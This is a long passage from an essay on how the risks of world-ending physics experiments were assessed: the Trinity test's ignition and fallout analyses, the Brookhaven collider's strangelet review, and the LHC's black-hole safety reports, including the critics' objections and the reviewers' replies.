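Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, ordered the test for 16 July 1945. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, to discuss postwar Europe and the war against Japan, and Carr writes that Truman needed to know before the meeting whether the bomb worked. The test could have been delayed, but waiting would have done harm while the fighting in the Pacific continued.

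Nobody had measured the nitrogen cross section, and the deadline does not explain why. The physicists had considered the question closed for about two years before anyone set the test date, and an extra week in July would not have been enough to get an accelerator for the measurement. Their original reason for hurrying also ended when Germany surrendered in May. Compton wrote that he would rather accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind, but Carr describes no re-examination of the ignition question after the surrender.

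Groves had the clearest formal power to delay the test. Oppenheimer, as director of Los Alamos, had great practical power, because the test could hardly have gone ahead if he had declared it unsafe. Compton had been Oppenheimer's superior in 1942, and a refusal from him then might have changed the whole project. What he could have done in July 1945, with the bomb already on its tower in New Mexico, is much less clear.

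The weather did delay the test. The organisers had chosen 4:00 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep, so that fewer would see the flash. Then it rained, and rain could bring radioactive material down in concentrated patches. Firing on time risked heavy contamination, but waiting a day meant Truman would begin negotiations without knowing whether the bomb worked. They waited for the storm to pass, accepting that more people would be awake to see the explosion.

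Jack Hubbard, the meteorologist, could only advise. At about 4:45 he forecast that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal", and the senior leaders went ahead on that basis. In the final 45 seconds, only a malfunction or the chemist Donald Hornig, who sat at a cut-off switch, could have stopped the explosion. Hornig was waiting for an order to abort but did not receive one.

The Trinity test was delayed by an hour and a half because of the known danger of rain, but nobody asked for even that short a delay over the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

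### What civilian leaders knew

Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, has argued that the scientists kept the ignition question to themselves. The Real News Network summarised his view as "no scientist came forward to warn of the dangers to life on earth". In his book *The Doomsday Machine*, he claims more narrowly that there is no evidence that the scientists raised the question with civilian authorities.

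Some civilians in high positions certainly knew that ignition had been considered a possibility. James Conant, the chemist who chaired the government's National Defense Research Committee, watched the test from the base camp. He wrote afterwards that the flash lasted so long that he thought the atmosphere had ignited, a possibility people had joked about minutes earlier. Groves also knew by the time he heard Fermi taking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first, but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

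Conant and Groves, however, were part of the atomic programme. Ellsberg's claim is stronger for the people above them, such as Truman, Roosevelt before him, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. No known document shows that anybody told them about the ignition risk. The lack of documents is only weak evidence that nobody did, because people on this secret project often talked without taking notes, but no known evidence points the other way.

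Anders (1988) notes in *Who Approved the Trinity Test* that no law yet required presidential approval for the test. Officials later repeatedly assured Congress that Roosevelt had approved it, although he had died in April 1945.

People sometimes contrast this with Germany, where Hitler did hear about a similar danger. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a fission reaction could be kept under control, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star. Germany gave up on the bomb for a different reason, which Nautilus says was its scientists' doubt that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

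### The fallout analysis for the same test

The scientists treated fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air, very differently from the ignition risk. Medical staff at Los Alamos warned senior officials about fallout before the test. In a memorandum quoted by the National Security Archive, the scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns, which might then need to be evacuated.

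The laboratory could also rehearse the test, and on 7 May 1945 it blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with tubes of dissolved radioactive material to see where the material would go. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor responsible for radiation safety, estimated that 98% of it rose into the sky, much more than predicted. The rehearsal validated some of the analysis, but TNT could not reproduce the fireball or the fresh fission products of a nuclear explosion.

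About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose even under "the most extreme assumptions". He expected nobody outside the controlled area to be measurably exposed. Carr shows that planning for dangerous exposure continued anyway. The army assembled 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles for an evacuation and prepared a cover story about exploding gas shells. Monitors with instruments would drive set routes, and one physicist, Joseph Hoffman, had the authority to order people out.

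Two days before the test, the doctors and a few colleagues set the limits. They allowed a total of 75 roentgens (R), the unit of radiation exposure then in use, over two weeks, and "raised" the limit for evacuation to a peak of 15 R per hour. Carr gives today's limit for a US Department of Energy worker as about 5 R a year.

Oppenheimer's prediction proved wrong within hours. Part of the cloud drifted northeast and left detectable contamination over an area about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. At 8:30 a.m. Magee, who had helped write the warning, measured 20 R per hour in a canyon about 20 miles from the explosion. At 9:05 Hoffman recorded 15 R per hour, the evacuation limit, east of the hamlet of Bingham. He ordered no evacuation because the highest readings were in places the team believed were uninhabited.

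A couple named Ratliff lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon, and the officials who mapped the local population had missed them. Hempelmann and a colleague found the family the day after the test and decided not to move them for the time being. It had rained, and the doctors suspected that radioactive material had washed into the family's drinking water. Hempelmann later estimated that they received 49.4 R over six weeks, which was below the project's limit but about ten times what a worker may now receive in a year.

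The Ratliffs' dogs developed raw, bleeding paws, and the government bought 75 damaged cattle from two ranches. Fallout also contaminated the cardboard around Kodak film, which left spots on the film. Decades later, Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky." In 2020, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute concluded that the uncertainties were too great to firmly estimate how many cancers the test may have caused.

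The fallout analysis had a rehearsal, instruments, agreed limits and someone with the power to act. Its central prediction still failed, but these preparations gave the leaders a reason to wait for the rain to stop and allowed the monitors to discover within hours that the forecast was wrong. The ignition analysis was right, but it had none of these preparations, and nothing comparable could have helped if it had been wrong.

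### Bridgman's objection

In early 1946 the United States was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of tests at Bikini Atoll that included an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won that year's Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe, worried that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the safety argument. Even the best mind, he wrote, lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". He added that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak.

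Bridgman feared that the public would find out how thin the evidence was and turn against science in general, perhaps ending "all scientific freedom", though he did not really expect the oceans to burn. His objection was practical, because even if the physics was right, the people outside the project who were being asked to trust Bethe's argument could not tell whether it was sound or careless.

Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded Bridgman's letter to Groves on 13 March. Two days later, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Bethe explaining why neither air nor water could explode. There is no sign that the letter changed the plans for Crossroads, although it may have encouraged Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation. They finished LA-602 on 14 August 1946, three weeks after the underwater test.

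## The Brookhaven collider review and its revision after criticism

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven fires two beams of gold nuclei at each other at nearly the speed of light. Physicists hoped the collisions would melt the nuclei into loose quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, and planned to start in the autumn of 1999. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter from W. L. Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply from Frank Wilczek of the Institute for Advanced Study. Wilczek brought up strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter, and compared them to "ice-9", a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz suspected in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that this comparison had set off the public alarm. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* ran the headline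 "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek to collect the safety arguments in a single report. All four physicists held posts outside the laboratory, but their review was not independent by the strict definition, because the laboratory's director had commissioned it and the Department of Energy, which was responsible for the collider, paid for part of their research.

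The Brookhaven review considered three possible disasters. It dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding nuclei is far too weak. It also considered whether a collision could shift empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Most of the report is about the third possibility, strangelets.

### The strangelet scenario

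Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Two identical quarks can't occupy the same state, so each quark added to a dense lump has to take a higher energy than the last. A third kind, the strange quark, would have its own low-energy states to fill, which might make up for its greater mass. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with many strange quarks could therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to become strange quarks at the same time.

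According to Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the collider could make a dangerous strangelet only if four things were true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Searches had found no sign of any.
- Very small lumps of it also hold together for a while, since two gold nuclei contain only about 400 protons and neutrons between them. Theory suggests that small lumps are less stable than large ones.
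- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump. The four physicists knew of no plausible way for this to happen, and thought it even less likely at RHIC than at weaker accelerators that had already run.
- The lump settles at a negative electric charge. Strange quarks are heavy, so a lump should contain slightly too few of them, which would make it positive.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would repel other nuclei, gather some electrons and stay in the collider wall as an unusual kind of atom. A negative one would attract the nearest nucleus and absorb it. This would make it positive, but it would then absorb electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100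 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no barrier to this growth once it had begun.

The Brookhaven reviewers argued mainly that several separate theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong for the collider to cause a disaster. They admitted that physicists could not calculate the behaviour of quarks precisely, and proposed to trust the theory only where it gave a margin of many orders of magnitude. They did not estimate the probability of any of the four conditions.

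### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Nature has been running similar collisions for billions of years. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei, and they strike the Moon directly because it has no atmosphere. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, one of them should have consumed the Moon by now. Jaffe and colleagues turned this into a risk bound, a number that the probability should not exceed:

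- Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times, at energies like those of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator.
- Most strangelets made this way would break up. The beams at RHIC meet head-on, so some debris can come out almost at rest, but a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, and the debris flies on into the soil. To allow for this, the four physicists counted only one lunar collision in a million, which leaves 10²².
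- RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years. Since 10²² collisions have not destroyed the Moon, the chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet should be below 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 10²², or 2 in 100 billion.

This assumes that iron is a good substitute for gold and that the lower energy is at least as dangerous. The bound gets weaker as the lunar collisions become more like those at RHIC, because very heavy and very energetic cosmic rays are rare. The review went through two main versions, and the bounds changed between them:

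| Lunar collisions used for comparison | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energies | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, AGS energies | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energies | No useful bound | No useful bound |

Jaffe and colleagues gave the most weight to the first row because theory predicted that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets. That reason is sensible, but it makes the strongest "empirical" bound depend on the theory it is supposed to back up.

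Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets form only in collisions between very heavy nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only almost at rest. In that case no strangelet would survive on the Moon, so the Moon's existence is not evidence that RHIC is safe. They looked instead at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift until a new star swept them up, and would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so such strangelets must be very rare. This limits the chance of producing one to 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, the limit would be a hundred times weaker.

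Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways both arguments could fail. If only gold-on-gold collisions make dangerous strangelets, none of the lunar bounds hold. The supernova bound fails if a strangelet lives long enough to start growing in the collider wall but decays long before a star can form around it. Kent also questioned whether positively charged strangelets were harmless everywhere, since one that reached the Sun, perhaps on a spacecraft built with reused detector parts, might start a runaway reaction there.

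In their second version, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that no purely empirical bound was fully satisfactory. They also correctly pointed out that finding a loophole in the evidence doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more likely. The decay loophole doesn't affect the lunar argument, so both arguments would fail only if two separate unfavorable physical conditions held at once.

### Would anyone be left to notice?

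To assess the risk that the collider would trigger a collapse of empty space, Jaffe and colleagues relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and "our existence is evidence" that none of them triggered a collapse.

People always find that their own surroundings have survived, because nobody would exist to record a collapse. This is true whether such disasters are common or rare, so survival alone is weak evidence that they are rare. This observer selection effect may also weaken the lunar argument, because if the Moon had exploded like a small supernova, probably no one on Earth would be alive to notice. The argument from distant stars largely avoids the problem, since astronomers can safely observe and count the explosions of other stars.

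Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this objection in 2005, in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, and offered a way round it. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few planets would last long enough for observers to appear late. The Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom compared its age with estimates of when other planets formed and concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

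That limit is about ten times looser than a naive inference from our survival would give, if one compares it with the age of the universe. The review's bound on a collapse of empty space for gold nuclei was 2 in 10²⁶, which would still be tiny if it were ten times looser. The limit depends on treating the Earth as a typical inhabited planet and on astronomers' estimates of when planets form.

### How many deaths a bound allows

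Kent was more troubled by what people said about the bounds than by the physics. He multiplied them by the 6 billion people then alive:

- Dar and colleagues' main bound: 2 in 100 million × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths.
- The weakest numerical bound in the second Brookhaven version: 1 in 100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000 expected deaths.

These figures average two possible outcomes, an almost certain one in which nobody dies and a very unlikely one in which everybody does. Alvaro De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd" in *New Scientist*. Kent replied that people generally regard one large disaster as at least as bad as the same expected number of deaths spread out, and that the US government would not have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

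The figures are upper bounds on the risk, not predictions of it. A bound comes from the absence of something we would expect to see if the risk were higher, so the true risk could be anything lower, including zero. Kent thought it was exactly zero if current theory was correct. But he argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were equal to it. Otherwise the reassurance has to come from something else, such as the theory.

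Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were at their upper bound, the collider would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, and the chance of making at least one would be about 63%.

To find an acceptable limit, Kent looked at British rules for storing radioactive waste, which allowed roughly a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that would kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require an annual risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵. Even the strongest lunar bound, about 2 in 10¹² per year, is 2,000 times too weak. When Kent also counted the people who might live over the next billion years, the limit fell to 1 in 10²².

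Probably no safety analysis could meet such a standard, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be much larger than the risk it allows. Kent acknowledged that the benefits of the research might justify a looser limit, although nobody had made that case for RHIC. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a rival standard, under which a new risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps 1 in a billion per year. Kent objected that the existence of an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

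He wanted people to agree on a limit for acceptable risk well before an experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment. He also thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of early tests could have considerably lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk.

### What the second version withdrew

In the first version, the reviewers wrote that bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They also described Dar and colleagues' result as 100 million times below what safety required. The reviewers removed these statements after Kent criticised them. In the second version, they wrote that they "do not attempt to decide" what upper limit would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability of disaster against its consequences.

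In 2015 Kent suggested how such good physicists could have made the mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the assumptions behind the 1 in 10,000 bound, about 10,000 of them should already have formed and survived on the Moon. The Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving that, so its survival rules out near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore can't rule out a risk of that size.

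The second version gave stronger bounds, though its reassurances were weaker. To be cautious, the first version had deliberately ignored the fact that most strangelets made at RHIC would also break up before they could do harm. The second took this into account, which made the bounds ten times tighter. It also stressed that the bounds were not central to its case and that the theoretical arguments were enough on their own. Kent called this a defensible position but "not the case that was originally made and publicised". That is a little harsh, since the first version had also said that theory firmly excluded a catastrophe. The revision changed how much weight the public was supposed to put on the cosmic-ray argument.

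Kent's own paper also had an error, which doubled the weakest of the Brookhaven bounds. He corrected it in 2015, after the law professor Eric Johnson queried the figures.

### Approval and the first collisions

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) dates the first version to 28 September 1999, and Brookhaven issued a statement about it on 6 October. The second version was out by 10 September 2000, when Kent cited it. The collider started up the same year. The revised text still described Brookhaven as "now commissioning" the machine, which suggests that the reviewers wrote it before regular experiments began, though possibly after the first collisions.

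The date of the government's approval is less clear. Kent wrote that he understood the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He added that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again after the revision. He cited no approval document for either claim. The first is plausible, because any official who decided before the revision could only have read the original. Some indirect evidence supports the second, since Brookhaven was still directing readers of its website to the unamended version in April 2003, which would be odd if it had submitted a new one to the government.

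Officials might well have approved the collider again, since the conclusion had not changed and the bounds had improved, but they would have learned that the reviewers no longer called a 1 in 10,000 bound comfortable.

No outside body was well placed to insist on this. Johnson (2016) explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American law largely leaves federal agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments. The main statute for suing the government over injuries excludes this kind of policy decision and provides only money after the harm, which would be of little use if an experiment destroyed the world. Johnson contrasts this with how agencies treat private companies, where they often act on a one in a million chance of killing a single person.

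The Department of Energy and the laboratory could have delayed the start, as they faced no natural deadline. Waiting would have been expensive and delayed research. The reviewers wrote that they saw "no reason to delay". By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded the collider and extended its programme, and Johnson found that nobody had done a new safety assessment.

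## The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long under the French-Swiss border. CERN designed it to collide protons at 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), seven times the energy of its nearest rival, the Tevatron near Chicago. It also collides lead nuclei, much as Brookhaven collides gold nuclei, but most of the public argument about its safety concerned black holes.

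The Brookhaven reviewers had dismissed black holes because gravity between colliding particles is far too weak to make one. But by 2001, some physicists were working on theories in which space has extra dimensions, too small for anyone to have noticed. In these theories, gravity grows much faster than usual as particles get very close together. If it grew fast enough, the LHC would produce black holes far smaller than an atom.

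### Who reviewed the collider

CERN's director-general asked six physicists to study the risks, and they published their report in 2003. CERN described them as independent, although Johnson points out that one of the six worked there. They accepted that the LHC would make black holes if the new theories were right, but concluded that the black holes would evaporate at once.

The 2003 panel rested its whole case about black holes on Hawking radiation. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off energy and shrink, and that small ones do so fastest. Nearly all physicists accept this, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to radiate.

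In 2007, as journalists and the public asked more questions, CERN's management set up a second group of five physicists. Nobody presented this one as independent. Johnson counts all five as members of CERN's theory division, though the revised version of their report lists a post in Moscow for one of them, Igor Tkachev. The report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), updated the 2003 study with new work on black holes and several years of results from Brookhaven, which made strangelets look even less likely.

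Most of that new work came from Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had co-written one of the papers predicting black holes at the LHC. They spent nine months working out whether the Earth would be safe even if Hawking radiation did not exist. Anonymous referees reviewed their paper, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), for the journal *Physical Review D*.

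In May 2008 both documents went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists who advise the laboratory's governing Council. Five members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, wrote an assessment. CERN did not employ these reviewers, but they based their conclusion on the calculation that Giddings and Mangano had already done.

The claim of safety grew stronger as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger", and the committee said that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger and called it proof. Johnson is right to object, since the later reviewers had no new evidence to justify the stronger wording.

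He overstates two other criticisms. He writes that Ellis and colleagues abandoned the evaporation argument in 2008, but they still put it first and treated the astronomical evidence as a further safeguard. He also says that Giddings and Mangano never used the survival of the Sun as evidence, but they did so for black holes that carry an electric charge.

### A hundred thousand colliders' worth of cosmic rays

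Ellis and colleagues began with the Brookhaven reviewers' comparison with cosmic rays, but counted the ones that hit the Earth instead of the Moon. The sums are short:

- Each of the two largest detectors should record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over the collider's planned life.
- A cosmic-ray proton striking a proton at rest needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays at or above this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second.
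- The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² such cosmic rays have struck it.
- Dividing by the collisions in both detectors gives somewhat over 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions there as about a billion LHC programmes would. The figure for the visible universe is about 10³¹ programmes. CERN's public web page *The safety of the LHC* gives the Earth's figure as about a million instead of 100,000 and doesn't explain the difference, but a factor of ten hardly matters when the total is this large.

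The 2008 group acknowledged a much bigger problem with the comparison, which works only if the products of a cosmic-ray collision stay in the Earth long enough to do harm.

### Why a collider's black holes could stay behind

The LHC's beams collide head-on, as Brookhaven's do, so a black hole made there could be almost at rest, whereas one made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at nearly the speed of light.

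Most black holes made at the LHC would also escape the Earth. They would form when quarks or gluons inside the protons collide. The colliding particles rarely carry equal shares of the protons' momentum, so the black hole would usually move faster than 11 kilometres per second, the Earth's escape velocity. But a small fraction could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

Whether a cosmic-ray black hole stops in the Earth depends on its electric charge. A charged one steadily loses energy by pulling on the electrons it passes. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop ones with masses well above 100 TeV. (Physicists often give masses as energies. A proton is about 0.001 TeV.) The Earth and the Sun have survived, so charged black holes are either harmless or don't exist.

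Gravity is the only force that acts on a neutral black hole. The black hole is so small that it passes through atoms and slows down only when it hits something directly. Giddings and Mangano estimate that it would take about 3 million kilometres of rock to stop one, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. Neutral black holes could therefore have been passing through the planet since it formed without leaving a trace. The Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes, but this is not evidence that neutral black holes, the one kind that might be dangerous, are safe.

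It would be strange for a microscopic black hole to be both stable and electrically neutral. Black holes made from quarks should usually start with a charge. They could lose it through a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation, but no known consistent theory allows that process without Hawking radiation, which would make them evaporate. They should also decay for a more general reason. In quantum physics, a heavy object falls apart into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law prevents a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying. It should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano found these arguments very strong, but still examined what would happen if the arguments were wrong.

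### How fast a stable black hole would grow

Even a stable black hole trapped inside the Earth would start out extremely small, and at first it could absorb only the particles it ran into. As it grew, its gravity would start to pull whole nuclei away from their atoms, and eventually matter would flow into it from all sides.

How long this took would depend on the number of extra dimensions, because gravity is unusually strong only at distances smaller than their size. If there were many, each would have to be tiny. The black hole would outgrow the region of strong gravity while still smaller than an atom, and would then grow slowly because ordinary gravity is very weak at that scale. If there were only one or two, the region could be much larger and the black hole would grow quickly.

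Giddings and Mangano estimated how long a microscopic black hole would take to grow inside the Earth and inside a white dwarf, the dense remains of a dead star. For every uncertain assumption, they chose the option least favorable to their case, using the fastest growth that physics would allow in the Earth and the slowest in the white dwarf.

| Dimensions, including time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a white dwarf |
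|---|---|---|
| 5 (extreme case) | 300,000 years | Tens of years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | About 1,000 years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | The heaviest would not stop in the star |

The two shortest times for white dwarfs are not in their summary, but follow from their formulas.

With seven or more dimensions, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left, so it would pose no threat. With five or six, it could consume the Earth in less time than modern humans have existed, and the two physicists wrote that those times were "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

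### The evidence from white dwarfs

The safety argument required an object that could stop a neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light. A typical white dwarf packs the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth. Anything passing through its centre meets more than a million times as much matter as it would passing through the Earth.

White dwarfs contain enough matter to stop these black holes, though in some cases only just. The hardest to stop would have a mass of 14 TeV, equal to the full energy of an LHC collision. In five dimensions, about 5% of the matter along the diameter of a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would stop it, and in six dimensions about half would. In seven, stopping it would take a white dwarf at least 1.1 times as heavy as the Sun. Lighter white dwarfs could still stop the more worrying seven-dimensional black holes, because only the lighter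 black holes could grow in less than 20 billion years.

Cosmic rays also have to reach the star with enough energy left to make a black hole. A magnetic field bends their paths and makes them radiate energy, so Giddings and Mangano used only stars with weak fields. They also assumed that all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which went against the evidence available in 2008. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each of their collisions is much weaker. Even so, each suitable star should have made and trapped more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

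The last step was to find white dwarfs that were heavy enough, old enough and only weakly magnetic. Giddings and Mangano listed eight, four of them roughly 100 to 150 million years old and the other four at least a billion years old. If the LHC could make stable neutral black holes that grow quickly, none of these stars should exist.

They noted that one of the eight stars might be lighter than they had assumed. The four younger stars are also not much older than the 80 million years the seven-dimensional case allows. But one suitable star would be enough for the argument, and most of the eight have lasted at least 100,000 times as long as the five- and six-dimensional cases predict.

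They also state the result in a form that does not depend on the number of dimensions. Each of these theories has a crossover distance beyond which gravity behaves normally. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across), a black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed the white dwarfs. At least one of these results applies at every possible distance, and both apply between 15 and 200 ångströms.

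This evidence is much better than the 2003 report's because it relies on stars that astronomers can see instead of an effect that nobody has observed. It still depends on calculations, which no experiment can check directly, of how cosmic rays would make black holes and how a star would stop them. But most of a black hole's growth would take place at distances where physicists have thoroughly tested the relevant laws, whatever happens inside it.

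### The weaker case from neutron stars

White dwarfs can't stop the heaviest black holes if there are eight or more dimensions. The Earth would still be safe, because growth would take about 100 billion years, but Giddings and Mangano used neutron stars as a second line of evidence. Neutron stars are so dense that a neutral black hole would stop within a fraction of a millimetre and then consume the star in 10 million years at most.

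However, neutron stars have magnetic fields at least 100 million times as strong as the Earth's. Most cosmic rays would lose so much energy as they approached that their collisions would barely match the energy of the LHC's. Giddings and Mangano identified two cases that avoid this problem. Some neutron stars have an ordinary star as a close companion, and cosmic rays hitting the companion could make neutral black holes that fly on into the neutron star, unaffected by its magnetic field. Neutrinos could also reach the neutron star's surface because they carry no charge.

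The first route produces few black holes. If a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, a typical pair of stars would have produced about ten of the heaviest black holes in a billion years, and if nearly all were heavy nuclei, there might be none. The second route would produce thousands every million years, but in 2008 nobody had detected the neutrinos it needs. Giddings and Mangano therefore said that the neutron-star argument holds unless cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and the neutrinos are also missing or behave oddly. CERN's public summary omits this qualification and lists neutron stars beside white dwarfs as bodies whose survival rules out danger.

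The argument covers only the LHC. It would have to be redone for a higher-energy collider, which could produce heavier black holes that are harder to stop. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, redid it for a proposed successor with seven times the energy. In the abstract, they claim to rule out only charged stable black holes.

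### Plaga's objections

The best-known critic was Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen, who had trained in immunology and was known for his work on chaos theory. He calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. Two journals rejected his work. Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, and his colleague Domenico Giulini found that he had misunderstood general relativity.

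Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had moved to a German government office, was harder to dismiss. On 10 August 2008, seven weeks after Giddings and Mangano's paper became public, he posted a reply calling their work excellent but arguing that it left "a residual catastrophic risk".

Plaga's first argument used a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which some tiny black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking predicted. Plaga thought that such a black hole could grow fast and give off as much energy as 12 megatons of TNT every second, and that it might not have the same effect on a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano replied 19 days later that he had applied a formula inconsistently. They added two one-sentence objections, which they promised to explain later. Johnson found the reply thin, and Plaga denied the inconsistency. Casadio, Harms and a colleague gave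 a more convincing answer in early 2009, when they re-examined the model and argued that it did not allow a catastrophe.

Plaga's second argument was against Giddings and Mangano's assumption that a black hole must have at least three times the Planck mass. In these theories, the Planck mass is the mass at which gravity becomes strong. Plaga said that nobody understands gravity well enough to rule out lighter black holes, and that these might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Johnson, writing in late 2009, found that CERN had never replied.

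The objection has some force. By Giddings and Mangano's formula, lowering the minimum from three Planck masses to one means that a 14 TeV black hole in six dimensions would need about 19 times as much matter to stop it. That is roughly three times what their heaviest example of a white dwarf provides. A 7 TeV black hole would still just barely stop in a star as heavy as the Sun. Neutron stars would stop both kinds, but that evidence is subject to the qualifications about cosmic rays and neutrinos. This doesn't make a disaster likely, because Hawking radiation and several other things would also have to fail. But the white dwarf evidence leaves a small gap, and a few pages of published calculation could have shown its size.

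Plaga did not ask CERN to give up the experiment. He asked it to raise the energy in small steps.

### Did the reviewers share an interest in the machine?

Johnson, considering how a judge could decide such a case, wrote that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in a career in physics or in not falling into a black hole. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there to do their research, and the LHC had taken over almost all of its programme. Mangano worked for CERN. Giddings did not work there while he was writing the paper, but CERN had already accepted his application for a visiting post, which he took up in 2009.

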